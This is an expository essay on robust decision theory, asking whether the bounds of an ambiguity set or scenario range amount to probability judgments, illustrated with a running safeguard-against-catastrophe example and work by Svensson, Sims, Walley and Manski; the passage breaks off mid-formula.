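# How the Bounds of an Ambiguity Set or Scenario Range Encode Probability Judgments

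## What an ambiguity set is and why it needs bounds

Robust decision theory deals with choices for which nobody has a single trustworthy probability distribution. Instead of using one distribution over the possible states of the world, as expected-utility reasoning does, robust rules use a set of distributions and favour options that do reasonably well under every distribution in it. Economists and statisticians call this an ambiguity set or a set of priors, and philosophers usually call it a credal set. Somebody has to decide which distributions to include. If that decision is itself a judgment of probability, then people who adopt a robust rule to avoid naming probabilities still name them when they set the bounds.

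A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A prior is the probability distribution a person holds over all possible states of the world before seeing the evidence. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has one prior, revises it as evidence arrives, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Critics object to the precision this demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rise in global mean temperature of more than four degrees by 2080. The right credence may be 0.75, but it is hard to say why it should be that rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. A person with a set of priors need not choose a single number. The entry compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold precise opinions. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities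 that any member gives it.

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, presents the standard case for using sets of priors, which economists associate with Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single prior fits that pattern, because it would have to give both black and white in the unknown urn a probability below one half. Suppose a person allows every prior that gives black in the unknown urn a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and values each bet by its worst expected payoff over that set. A bet that pays one unit is then worth 0.3 to her on either colour in the unknown urn and 0.5 in the known one. She is following the maxmin rule, which selects the option whose worst expected result over the ambiguity set is best. Her bounds determine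 how strongly she prefers the known urn. If they were 0.49 and 0.51, she would pay only 0.01 more to bet on it.

### A catastrophe and a safeguard

Expert estimates of the probability of some catastrophes, such as a disaster caused by advanced AI, differ widely. Suppose such a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a safeguard that costs 2 units would cut its probability by a tenth, from p to 0.9p. The expected loss is 1,000p without the safeguard and 2 + 900p with it. These are equal when 100p = 2, so the break-even probability is 2%. To decide whether to buy the safeguard, a person with a precise credence only needs to know whether it is above or below 2%.

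Doctors face a decision with the same structure when they choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give the general threshold, which is the loss from treating someone healthy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating someone ill. In the safeguard case this is 2 / (2 + 98), again 2%. Thresholds this low are used in practice. An American oncology guideline they cite recommends considering preventive drugs once a woman's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%.

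Now suppose the decision maker will commit only to a lower bound L and an upper bound U on p. Both expected losses rise with p, so under maxmin the worst case for either option is p = U. The worst-case expected loss is then 1,000U without the safeguard and 2 + 900U with it. Adopting the safeguard has the smaller worst-case loss exactly when 100U > 2, that is, when U exceeds 2%, whatever the value of L.

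Minimax regret compares the options differently. As Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, defines it, the regret of an option in a given state is the distance between its result and the best result available in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Treat each possible value of p as a state. Declining has a regret of 100p − 2 whenever p is above 2%, and adopting has a regret of 2 − 100p whenever p is below it. If the interval straddles 2%, the largest regrets are 100U − 2 for declining and 2 − 100L for adopting. Adoption wins when

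2 − 100L < 100U − 2, or (L + U)/2 > 2%.

So a minimax-regret decision maker adopts the safeguard only if the midpoint of the interval exceeds the break-even probability of 2%. With bounds of 0.1% and 3%, a maxmin decision maker adopts it because the upper bound is above 2%, but a minimax-regret decision maker declines it because the midpoint is 1.55%. If the whole interval lies on one side of 2%, the same option is best under every prior in it, and both decision makers choose that option.

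The midpoint condition is more fragile than the maxmin one. One reason is that it depends on measuring regret against what someone who knew the probability would have chosen, as Dominitz and Manski do. Measuring regret against what someone who knew the outcome would have chosen gives declining a regret of 998 when the safeguard would have averted the disaster, and adopting a regret of 2 in all other cases. The expected regrets are then 99.8p for declining and 2 − 0.2p for adopting. Adoption is preferred when 99.8U + 0.2L > 2, which is almost the same as the maxmin condition.

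It also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Manski proves that a mixture always does better on this criterion when the threshold lies inside the interval and the decision maker can randomise or protect a fraction of what is at risk. With bounds of 0.1% and 3%, the best mixture is to adopt with probability (3 − 2)/(3 − 0.1), about 34%, which lowers the maximum regret from 1 unit to 0.66.

Finally, an option's regret depends on which other options are available. If we add a stronger safeguard that costs 12 units and halves the catastrophe's probability, it has the smallest expected loss of the three at p = 3%, 27 units. The regret there rises to 3 for doing nothing and to 2 for the cheap safeguard. The strong safeguard has a regret of 11.5 at p = 0.1%, which rules it out, but adding it gives the cheap safeguard the smallest maximum regret. With only two options, the same rule favored doing nothing.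 The running example therefore keeps to two options and an all-or-nothing choice.

### Ways of drawing the set

Manski's planner "specifies a state space listing the states considered possible". The main methods for doing this ask for quite different inputs.

The simplest ambiguity set is a probability interval, which contains every prior π with L ≤ π(A) ≤ U, where A is the catastrophe. It restricts only the probability of A.

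Two other methods start from a baseline model, a single distribution π₀ that the decision maker takes as her best guess, and build a neighbourhood around it. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, treats both as common approaches in robust Bayesian work. Epsilon-contamination, which *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) traces to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, uses the set

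{(1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q any distribution whatever}.

The decision maker gives the baseline a weight of 1 − ε and gives the remaining weight, ε, to any distribution q. If the baseline probability of the catastrophe is p₀, the lower probability is (1 − ε)p₀, where q rules the catastrophe out, and the upper probability is (1 − ε)p₀ + ε, where q makes it certain. The set contains only the baseline when ε = 0 and grows as ε increases. For a rare event, the range widens almost entirely upward. For example, a baseline of 1% with ε = 2.5% gives a range from 0.98% to 3.5%.

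An entropy ball limits the alternatives by their distance from the baseline. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, place such a ball around what they call an approximating model, to represent a decision maker who thinks the model is good but slightly wrong. The measure of distance is relative entropy, the average under the alternative distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. For a single event, an alternative probability q belongs to the ball of radius η when

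q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ η.

With a baseline of 1% and a radius of 0.019, the largest admissible q is about 3.5%, almost the same as in the contamination case. The lower end is very different, because moving from 1% to zero uses only about 0.01 of relative entropy, so the ball includes priors that give the catastrophe zero probability. The midpoint is therefore 1.7%, against 2.2% for the contaminated set, and a minimax-regret decision maker rejects the safeguard with the ball but accepts it with the contaminated set, even though the baseline and upper bound are practically the same. Another difference matters for unprecedented events. If the baseline gives the catastrophe zero probability, no entropy ball of finite radius contains a prior that gives it more, whereas the contaminated set includes such priors for any ε above zero.

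A decision maker may also list models. The upper and lower probabilities are then the highest and lowest that any model on the list gives. Users often add every weighted average of the models, which produces the convex hull of the list. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) works through a case in which four models put the probability of an outcome at 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.15, so the list runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Contaminating each model as well widens the range to between 0.09 and 0.58. A fifth model would change the bounds of the list only if its probability were below 0.1 or above 0.4, regardless of how good the model was.

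A scenario range is a set of possible futures, or of parameter values, with no probabilities attached. It can still be translated exactly into a set of priors. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) considers a set of admissible financial shocks and notes that guarding against the worst of them is the same as applying maxmin to priors that each put probability one on a single shock. Adding every mixture of those priors doesn't change the worst-case expected value, because expected value is linear in the prior and so reaches its minimum at an extreme point. The probabilities a range implies therefore depend on what its scenarios describe. If they are values of p from 0.1% to 3%, the range is a probability interval. If they are the two outcomes "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the upper probability of catastrophe is 100%, and removing "catastrophe" from the list lowers it to zero.

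| Way of drawing the set | Inputs in the example | Range for the catastrophe | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability interval | Bounds of 0.1% and 3% | 0.1% to 3% | Adopt | Decline |
| Epsilon-contamination | Baseline 1%, ε = 2.5% | 0.98% to 3.5% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Entropy ball | Baseline 1%, radius 0.019 | 0 to 3.5% | Adopt | Decline |
| List of models | Three models giving 0.2%, 0.8% and 3% | 0.2% to 3% | Adopt | Decline |
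| Scenario range | The two outcomes themselves | 0 to 100% | Adopt | Adopt |

### What the axioms leave open

The theory behind maxmin does not specify which set to use. It rests on a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. They begin with a person's preferences among acts, where an act fixes what she receives in each state of the world. Several of their conditions come from ordinary expected utility: she can rank all acts consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and she never ranks an act below another that it matches or beats in every state. They weaken the usual independence condition, requiring only that her ranking of two acts stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same constant act, one that gives her the same thing in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between two acts, she finds a mixture of them at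 least as good as either, since the mixture hedges.

They prove that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she had a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors, and ranked acts by their minimum expected utility over that set. The set is unique unless she is indifferent among all acts.

The proof derives the set from the decision maker's choices. In the running example, suppose the safeguard is offered at a rising price. A maxmin decision maker buys at price c as long as 100U > c, so the price at which she stops, divided by 100, is her upper bound. Someone who stops at 3.5 units has an upper bound of 3.5%, and someone who stops at 1.5 units has an upper bound of 1.5%. Both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. It also does not settle whether the set reflects what a person believes or how cautious she is.

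Hansen and colleagues also complain that the theory "leaves open how to specify" the set in particular applications. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent compare this gap to one in the theory of risk, where the axioms typically leave the form of the utility function open and the analyst has to get it from another source. Minimax regret has the same gap, because the theorem by the economist Jörg Stoye that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on also derives a set of priors from a person's choices.

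In an example from Lim, an official must decide whether to approve a policy based on a study done in another population. The effect in that population was either −2 or +2, with equal probability, and the effect in her own may differ from it by up to 1 in either direction. If she allows every pattern of differences within that limit, the worst expected effect of approval is −1, and she rejects the policy under maxmin. If she also believes that the differences average out to zero, the worst expected effect is 0, and approval is as good as rejection. Her belief about the average is an example of the missing input, because it is a substantive claim about the two populations that no axiom supplies. Dropping all restrictions has a drawback too. In the running example, a maxmin decision maker who used the vacuous set, which contains every possible prior, would pay up to 100 units for the safeguard.

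### Three meanings of "a probability judgment"

Whether setting such bounds amounts to judging probabilities depends on what counts as a probability judgment, and the phrase covers at least three things.

A probability judgment can mean a precise credence in an event. On the betting interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person has a credence of 2% in a catastrophe if she is indifferent between buying and selling, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A maxmin decision maker with bounds of 0.1% and 3.5% has no such price. At 2 cents she would refuse to buy, because the ticket might be worth only 0.1 cents, and she would refuse to sell, because it might be worth 3.5 cents.

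This holds only if the bounds describe her actual state of mind. Isaac Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that Bayesians often confuse an indeterminate judgment with a definite credence that nobody, including the person who holds it, can measure exactly. In the second case, the interval is a margin of error around that credence.

A probability judgment can also be one-sided, as when someone says that the catastrophe has a probability of no more than 5%. This leaves everything below 5% open. In betting terms, she will sell the ticket for anything above 5 cents but hasn't said when she would buy it. Setting the upper bound U of an ambiguity set at 5% is a stronger judgment, because "no more than 5%" is also true for a person whose bound is 1%. Setting U at 5% excludes every prior above 5% and also keeps those just below it. In the running example, keeping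 those priors leads to adoption. A maxmin decision maker buys the safeguard because she has kept some prior above 2%, and she would also buy it if her bound were 50%.

The judgment may instead be about priors rather than directly about the event. Someone may think that a model putting the catastrophe at 3% is credible and that one putting it at 30% is not. She may only sort priors into those she admits and those she excludes, or she may rank them. Hill surveys several ranking schemes, from nested sets held with different degrees of confidence to a full probability distribution over the priors. A full distribution brings back a precise credence because she can average over it, which she cannot do if she has only sorted the priors. If she gives a weight of 0.8 to a prior of 0.5% and 0.2 to a prior of 3.5%, her average is 1.1%. An expected-utility maximiser with that figure declines the safeguard,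 while someone applying maxmin to the same two priors adopts it.

A person can therefore refuse to judge in one of these senses while judging in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi as saying that refusing to give a determinate probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. So a decision maker who sets her upper bound at 3.5% may well have no precise credence in the catastrophe. It is harder to see how she avoids a one-sided judgment about it, because under maxmin she pays exactly as much for the safeguard as a Bayesian whose credence is 3.5%.

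## The view that a bound is a probability judgment

Bayesian critics of robust rules think that equality is no coincidence. In their view, a decision maker who sets her upper bound at 3.5% has chosen the number that determines her decision, and calling it the edge of a set only spares her from defending it as a credence. They argue that the worst case over an ambiguity set lies on its edge, so the edge determines the choice. A prior beyond the edge has no influence, just as if a Bayesian had given it zero weight. The choice depends on which side of the break-even probability the edge falls, so they conclude that whoever draws the edge settles the question a credence would have settled.

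### Why the edge of the set decides

An option's expected loss under a prior π is the sum Σ π(s)ℓ(s), where ℓ(s) is its loss in state s. This sum is linear in the prior, so if π is a mixture λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂ of two other priors, its expected loss is the same mixture of the expected losses under π₁ and π₂ and cannot be larger than both. Every prior in the interior of a closed, convex set is a mixture of priors on the edge, so at least one prior on the edge gives the largest expected loss in the set.

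Minimax regret has the same property. An option's regret is a convex function of p, so its maximum over an interval is at one of the ends. The midpoint condition for the safeguard therefore depends only on L and U.

When several events matter, the edge has corners, and the upper and lower probabilities of single events do not describe it fully. The statistician Peter Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives an example about a football match. Someone judges that the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The priors that fit these judgments form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw are equally likely and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and a draw and a loss each have probability 1/4. At the third, all three results are equally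 likely. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw is worth 0, 1/4 and 0 at these corners, so its worst expected value is 0. If she reports only the upper and lower probability of each result, and an analyst works with every prior that fits the report, the analyst's set has two more corners. At one of them, a win has probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, so the bet's worst expected value falls from 0 to −1/6 even though the upper and lower probabilities are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these probabilities summarize a set and leave information out. In the running example only one event matters, so maxmin depends only on U.

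Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, presses the point about edges against the use of maxmin in monetary policy. He works with ranges of parameter values, not with priors. In his model, next year's inflation is γ times this year's inflation, plus α times the output gap (the distance of output from its normal level), plus a random shock. The central bank knows only that α lies between α₁ and α₂ and γ between γ₁ and γ₂. It has to choose f, the size of the output gap it will create to counter each point of inflation. If it cares only about inflation, its loss grows with |γ − αf|, and for any f the worst pair of values is a corner of the range, either (α₁, γ₂) or (α₂, γ₁). The best policy is

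f = (γ₁ + γ₂)/(α₁ + α₂).

With α between 0.4 and 0.6 and γ between 0.8 and 1, f is 1.8. If the bank raises the upper limit on γ to 1.2, f rises to 2, even if there is little evidence that γ could be that high. Proponents had presented robust control as needing fewer prior assumptions than a Bayesian method. Svensson answers that robust control puts those assumptions into the set instead, where they are "crucial to the outcome".

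A small change in a bound can determine whether a policymaker acts at all. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) solves a model in which a policymaker tries to offset a shock without knowing how strongly her instrument works. If she thinks each unit of policy removes between 0.1 and 1.9 units of the shock, then by his formula her robust response to a one-unit shock is one unit of policy. If she lowers the bottom of the range to −0.1, so that policy might make matters slightly worse, her robust response is to do nothing.

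Svensson grants that the outcome might be less sensitive to the choice of set if the worst model lay inside the set rather than on its boundary. This can happen with a range of parameter values, because loss need not be linear in a parameter. For example, a pathogen might kill the most people at a middling fatality rate if deadlier strains die out before they spread. Raising the top of the range from 90% to 95% would then leave the worst case unchanged. But expected loss is always linear in the probability of a single event, so the worst case for that probability is always at one end of its range.

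### What leaving a prior out amounts to

Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, describe a firm considering an investment that earns a profit in one state and makes a loss in the other. The firm finds a range of probabilities for the good state plausible, and under maxmin it acts as if the lowest probability in that range were the correct one. They also restate Svensson's complaint that a model on the boundary shapes the policy, while a model just outside it is ignored.

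In the running example, three models put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. A Bayesian would weight the models by her second-order beliefs. If she splits the weight she doesn't give the 3% model evenly between the other two, which average 0.5%, she adopts the safeguard only if the 3% model has more than 60% of the weight, because her overall probability then exceeds the 2% threshold (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2%). A maxmin decision maker adopts it if the 3% model is on the list and declines it otherwise. For this decision, removing the model has the same effect as cutting its weight from 100% to zero, and the maxmin decision maker cannot give it a weight in between.

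Svensson adds that a Bayesian might find the models on the boundary extremely improbable, in which case very unlikely models dominate the policy. Barlevy replies that robust rules are meant for people who cannot assign probabilities to the models and therefore cannot call the worst case unlikely. This is a fair defence of including the priors in the set, but it makes excluding others harder to justify. A decision maker with no basis for calling a 3% model unlikely needs some other reason to leave out a 30% one. Barlevy concedes that in most macroeconomic applications theory determines neither the benchmark model nor the permitted distance from it.

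He contrasts them with a puzzle in which the problem itself specifies the set of possibilities. A hiker walks one mile into a dense forest from a long straight road, at right angles to it, takes a nap, and wakes up not knowing which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow the circle of radius one mile around his starting point, which guarantees that he reaches the road within 1 + 2π, or about 7.28 miles. The best possible path guarantees that he reaches it within about 6.40 miles. The set of possibilities includes every direction, regardless of which directions anyone thinks are likely, so the critics' claim is false for some bounds. But the claim applies again if the hiker doubts that he walked exactly one mile, because he must then decide which distances to guard against.

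### Converting ε and the radius into an upper probability

Both ε and the radius of an entropy ball can be converted into a probability of catastrophe, though neither looks like one. Under epsilon-contamination, the upper probability is (1 − ε)p₀ + ε, which equals 0.01 + 0.99ε when the baseline p₀ is 1%. A maxmin decision maker adopts the safeguard when this exceeds 2%, which happens when ε is greater than 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%.

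For the entropy ball, relative entropy grows steadily as q moves up from the baseline. The ball therefore contains probabilities above 2% exactly when its radius exceeds the relative entropy of 2% itself:

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.01386 − 0.00995 ≈ 0.0039.

The same two formulas give the ε and the radius that correspond to any other upper probability.

| Upper probability | ε | Radius | Most she would pay for the safeguard | Choice at a price of 2 |
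|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.51% | 0.0011 | 1.5 units | Decline |
| 2% | 1.01% | 0.0039 | 2 units | Indifferent |
| 3% | 2.02% | 0.0132 | 3 units | Adopt |
| 5% | 4.04% | 0.0413 | 5 units | Adopt |
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.144 | 10 units | Adopt |

If two advisers disagree about whether ε should be 0.5% or 2%, then for this decision they are therefore disagreeing about whether the upper probability is below or above 2%. The same is true of two advisers who disagree about whether the radius should be 0.001 or 0.01.

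The conversion also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.1%, the thresholds are an ε of about 1.90% and a radius of about 0.041. A radius of 0.02 leads to adoption from a baseline of 1% but to refusal from a baseline of 0.1%. No radius is modest or generous in itself, so someone who reports only that she allowed for "moderate" errors in her model has not given enough information to predict her choice.

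Minimax regret depends on whether the midpoint of the range exceeds 2%, so its thresholds are different. Under contamination of the 1% baseline, the midpoint is 0.01 + 0.49ε, which passes 2% when ε is about 2.04%. For the entropy ball, the lower end of the range reaches zero at a radius of about 0.01, so the midpoint passes 2% only when the upper end passes 4%, at a radius of about 0.026. These conditions are harder to state in words than "the upper probability exceeds 2%", but they are also conditions on the probability of the catastrophe.

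### Checking the bounds against beliefs

If an ε or a radius implies a probability, a decision maker can ask herself whether she believes it. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, recommends doing this routinely. He regards maxmin as a shortcut that can be useful for generating a prior nobody had thought of, but says its users should compare the result with a more direct assessment of their beliefs and discard it if the beliefs it implies obviously make no sense. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a similar plausibility test decades earlier. Suppose the decision maker in the running example chooses an ε of 10% because it is a round number. Her upper probability is then 10.9%, and she would pay up to 10.9 units for the safeguard. If she thinks it absurd to act as though the catastrophe had about one chance in nine, her ε is too large.

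The check is not always possible. Barlevy points out that the hiker's 6.40-mile path is not the shortest on average under any probability distribution over the direction of the road, so the hiker has no implied belief to examine. The safeguard example does have an implied belief, because both options do worst under the same prior.

Sims worried at least as much about sets that are too narrow. The robust monetary models he reviewed, by Hansen and Sargent, by Marc Giannoni, and by Alexei Onatski and James Stock, all allowed for errors in a linear approximation to the economy near its steady state. He thought two other uncertainties were much more important. The first is whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run. Onatski and Stock's model allowed no such effect, and all three papers treated output above its non-inflationary level as no better than output below it. The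 second is the danger of a deflationary spiral, in which interest rates fall to zero and control of the price level passes to whoever sets taxes and spending. None of the models included the zero bound on interest rates.

A calculation in the same paper shows how little uncertainty about coefficients could change a policymaker's reaction to small deviations. She wants ax to be close to y, and knows only that a has mean ā and variance σ². Her best choice is x = āy/(ā² + σ²). If ā is 1 and σ² is 0.25, she sets x at 0.8y. When y is at its normal level of 10, the uncertainty moves her choice from 10 to 8. When y departs from that level by 0.1, the uncertainty changes her reaction by only 0.02. Models that describe only deviations from a steady state include just this smaller effect.

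Sims's examples are the best practical evidence for the claim that exclusion works like a zero weight. The modellers built sets in which interest rates could never get stuck at zero, which gave that event an upper probability of zero, without arguing that it was impossible. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero. Sims warns that the language of robustness can make this problem worse, since people who think they have dealt with "model uncertainty" may pay less attention to the assumptions they never varied. His point is a criticism of particular sets more than of the maxmin rule, since a Bayesian who put all her weight on the same linear models would have made the same mistake.

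### Buying and selling prices

Defenders of robust rules can reply that "no more than 5%" is a weaker statement than "exactly 5%", and that the difference shows in behaviour. Walley's theory of imprecise probability formalises this difference. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains that a precise probability presupposes that a person is willing, at almost any price, either to buy a bet or to sell it. Walley drops this assumption and lets the highest price at which she would buy differ from the lowest price at which she would sell. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, these two prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities. A precise probability is the special case in which they are equal.

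Suppose a ticket that pays 100 units if the catastrophe happens is offered at 3 units to people with no other stake in the outcome. Someone with a credence of 5% buys it. Someone with bounds of 0.1% and 5% neither buys nor sells at that price, because she would buy only below 0.1 units and sell only above 5.

A person can leave a gap between her buying and selling prices, but she can't set those prices however she likes. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, imagines a television contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. If he knows only that the urn has no black balls, he should be willing to buy the prize for up to 5,000 euros and to sell it for anything over 10,000, and between those prices he need not trade. Suppose instead that he doesn't know whether the urn has black balls,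 but would still pay 5,000 euros for this prize and 5,500 for another that is worth 9,000 on black, 5,000 on red and nothing on green. Together they cost him 10,500 euros and never return more than 10,000. Walley's condition of coherence rules out such prices. It also requires a person's price for each bet to reflect what her other prices imply about it. So in this theory a bound is a commitment to trade, and an upper bound of 5% is by definition a one-sided probability judgment. Walley's account supports the critics on this point, but it does not require a credence behind the bound.

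The reply is weaker for people who would themselves suffer the catastrophe, whom the ticket example left out. Such a person already faces an expected loss of 1,000p. If she buys the ticket at price c, her expected loss becomes c + 900p, as in the safeguard problem, and under maxmin she buys at any price below 100U. If she sells one, her expected loss becomes 1,100p − c, and she sells at any price above 100U. With U at 5%, her buying and selling prices are both 5 units. They are equal because maxmin is applied to her whole position, and the worst case is at U as long as that position gets worse as p rises. In trades of this kind, she is indistinguishable from a Bayesian with a credence of 5%. Her buying and selling prices still differ if she uses Walley's own standard and accepts a trade only when the trade taken alone has a non-negative expected value under every prior in her set. But with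 a lower bound of 0.1%, she would then pay at most 0.1 units for the safeguard.

### Objections to the gap, and what remains

Some Bayesians think a rational person cannot have such a gap. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a claim, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 dollars if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of 5 dollars. Someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse each in turn, because the worst expected value is −5 dollars for the first bet and −7.50 for the second. In a later correction, Elga concedes that a maxmin decision maker who looks ahead accepts both, because she foresees that once she has taken the first bet, she will take the second to secure the profit. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities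 be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Sims makes the related complaint that someone who applies maxmin afresh to each new set of options may make choices that fit no single prior, and may accept a collection of bets that is certain to lose money. This happens because maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if a person would prefer an option whichever way an event turned out, she should also choose it when she does not know how the event will turn out. Barlevy answers that obeying the principle is a matter of taste, and notes that expected-utility maximisers can also be led into some money-losing bets.

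New information raises a different difficulty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, discuss an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 on red or yellow, and another pays 10 on black or yellow. For a maxmin decision maker who allows every proportion, the worst expected payoffs are 6.67 and 3.33, so she plans to take the bet on red or yellow. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule, the probability of red now runs from 0 to 2/3 and that of black from 1/3 to 1. The worst expected payoffs become 0 and 3.33, and she switches bets. She knew she might learn this, and it gave her no reason to think her plan mistaken, because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Proposed repairs either restrict the information she may receive or let her tastes influence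 how she updates. The published version of the critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), concludes that sets of priors "have little to do with" belief as economists understand and use it.

These objections may be good reasons not to use maxmin, but they also count against the idea that a bound is really a credence. A person whose upper bound was her credence would obey the sure-thing principle and stick to her plan in the urn example. If Sims is right that no single prior can fit maxmin behaviour, the bounds behind it cannot in general amount to a precise credence, even though they lead to the same choice as one in the safeguard example.

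The critics do establish a one-sided judgment, more firmly for people who decline the safeguard than for those who adopt it. To decline under maxmin, a decision maker must keep U at or below 2%, so she excludes every higher prior and acts on the claim that the catastrophe has a probability of at most 2%. To adopt, she only has to leave some prior above 2% in the set. She then refuses to claim that the probability is at most 2%, but she doesn't assert that it is higher.

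Whether she has also judged the priors themselves depends on why she set the bound where she did. Comparing an excluded prior to one with zero weight describes the effect of leaving it out but doesn't explain why she did so. She may have found the excluded priors not credible. Or she may have followed a rule such as the one Giordani and Söderlind take from Hansen and Sargent, which keeps the models that would be hard to tell apart from the baseline with the available data. In that case, the exclusions depended at least partly on the data.

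## The view that bounds report what the evidence leaves open

Defenders of robust rules can justify excluding a prior without appealing to belief. On their account, an ambiguity set contains every prior that the available information has not ruled out, however odd the decision maker finds it. If someone asks why her upper bound is 3.5%, she can point to the record. An optimist and a pessimist with the same information should arrive at the same set, and its bounds should change only when the information does.

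This view also answers the complaint that excluding a prior amounts to giving it zero weight. A Bayesian gives zero weight to whatever contradicts the facts she has, and nobody calls that prejudice. The complaint has force only when a decision maker excludes a prior that the facts allow. The view therefore depends on how much of a set's boundary the available information can determine, and it seems most plausible when that information comes from a count.

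### Known constraints

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. From this description, a person can work out that red has a probability of 1/3 and that black has a probability between 0 and 60/90, or 2/3. Under maxmin, a bet that pays one unit on red is worth 1/3 and the same bet on black is worth 0. If she learns that at least 10 of the balls are black, her lower bound for black rises to 1/9 and her upper bound for yellow falls from 2/3 to 5/9. The range she can derive doesn't depend on her temperament, although she may choose to act on a narrower one.

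To get a probability from the count, she still has to assume that each ball is equally likely to be drawn and that whoever filled the urn described it honestly. Almost everyone would grant both assumptions, but the first is a fairly precise probability judgment.

Manski applied the same reasoning to missing data. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 1,000 past projects ended in a serious accident. She has files on 980 of them, 5 of which record an accident, and the other 20 files are lost. If none of the lost projects had an accident, the share is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If all of them did, it is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. In general,

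P(accident) = P(accident | file) × P(file) + P(accident | no file) × P(no file).

The files determine every term except P(accident | no file), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The distance between the bounds therefore equals the share of missing files, here two percentage points. Unlike a margin of sampling error, this distance would not shrink if the archive were larger but the same share of files were missing.

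If the next project offers the choice in the running example, where the safeguard breaks even at 2%, the lost files can change the decision. Without assumptions about them, the upper bound is 2.5%, so a maxmin decision maker adopts the safeguard, and the midpoint is 1.5%, so a minimax-regret decision maker declines it. An analyst who assumes that the lost files resemble the others gets a single figure, 5/980 or about 0.51%, and declines under either rule. One who assumes only that accidents were at most ten times as common among the lost files as among the others gets an upper bound of 0.6% and also declines. Both assumptions would be badly wrong if lawyers removed the files of projects that had accidents. Manski first reports the bounds without such assumptions, then shows how far each assumption narrows them, so that a reader can see which part of the conclusion came from the data.

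Bounds obtained this way are often too wide to use. Manski (1990) considered the effect of a treatment on a yes-or-no outcome. Nobody observes how the treated people would have fared untreated, or the reverse. Without an assumption about who received the treatment, such as random assignment, the bounds on its average effect are always one unit apart and always include zero. So without some further assumption, records of who used a safeguard and what happened to them cannot show that it helped anyone. The running example assumes that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk.

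The regulator's bounds also describe only the 1,000 past projects. To use them for a new project, she has to treat that project as a random draw from the same collection, much as the person with the urn treats the next ball.

### Sets that cover the true distribution

Most data come from samples, so even complete records would leave the underlying probability uncertain. Operations researchers handle this with distributionally robust optimization, which applies maxmin to an ambiguity set built from data. They usually require coverage, meaning that the set should contain the true distribution with a stated confidence, such as 95%. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision* (Guo, 2026) describes the standard construction, which Esfahani and Kuhn published in 2018. Its baseline is the distribution of the N observations. It measures distance from that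 baseline with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For an event whose two outcomes lie one unit apart, this is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the event, and the ambiguity set is an interval around the observed frequency.

If the set contains the true distribution, the true expected loss of the chosen option cannot exceed its worst expected loss over the set. A decision maker who uses a set with 95% coverage can therefore report that worst expected loss as an upper bound, and bounds produced this way will be correct at least 95% of the time.

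For large samples, the radius that secures this is

(ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)) raised to the power 1/max(m, 2),

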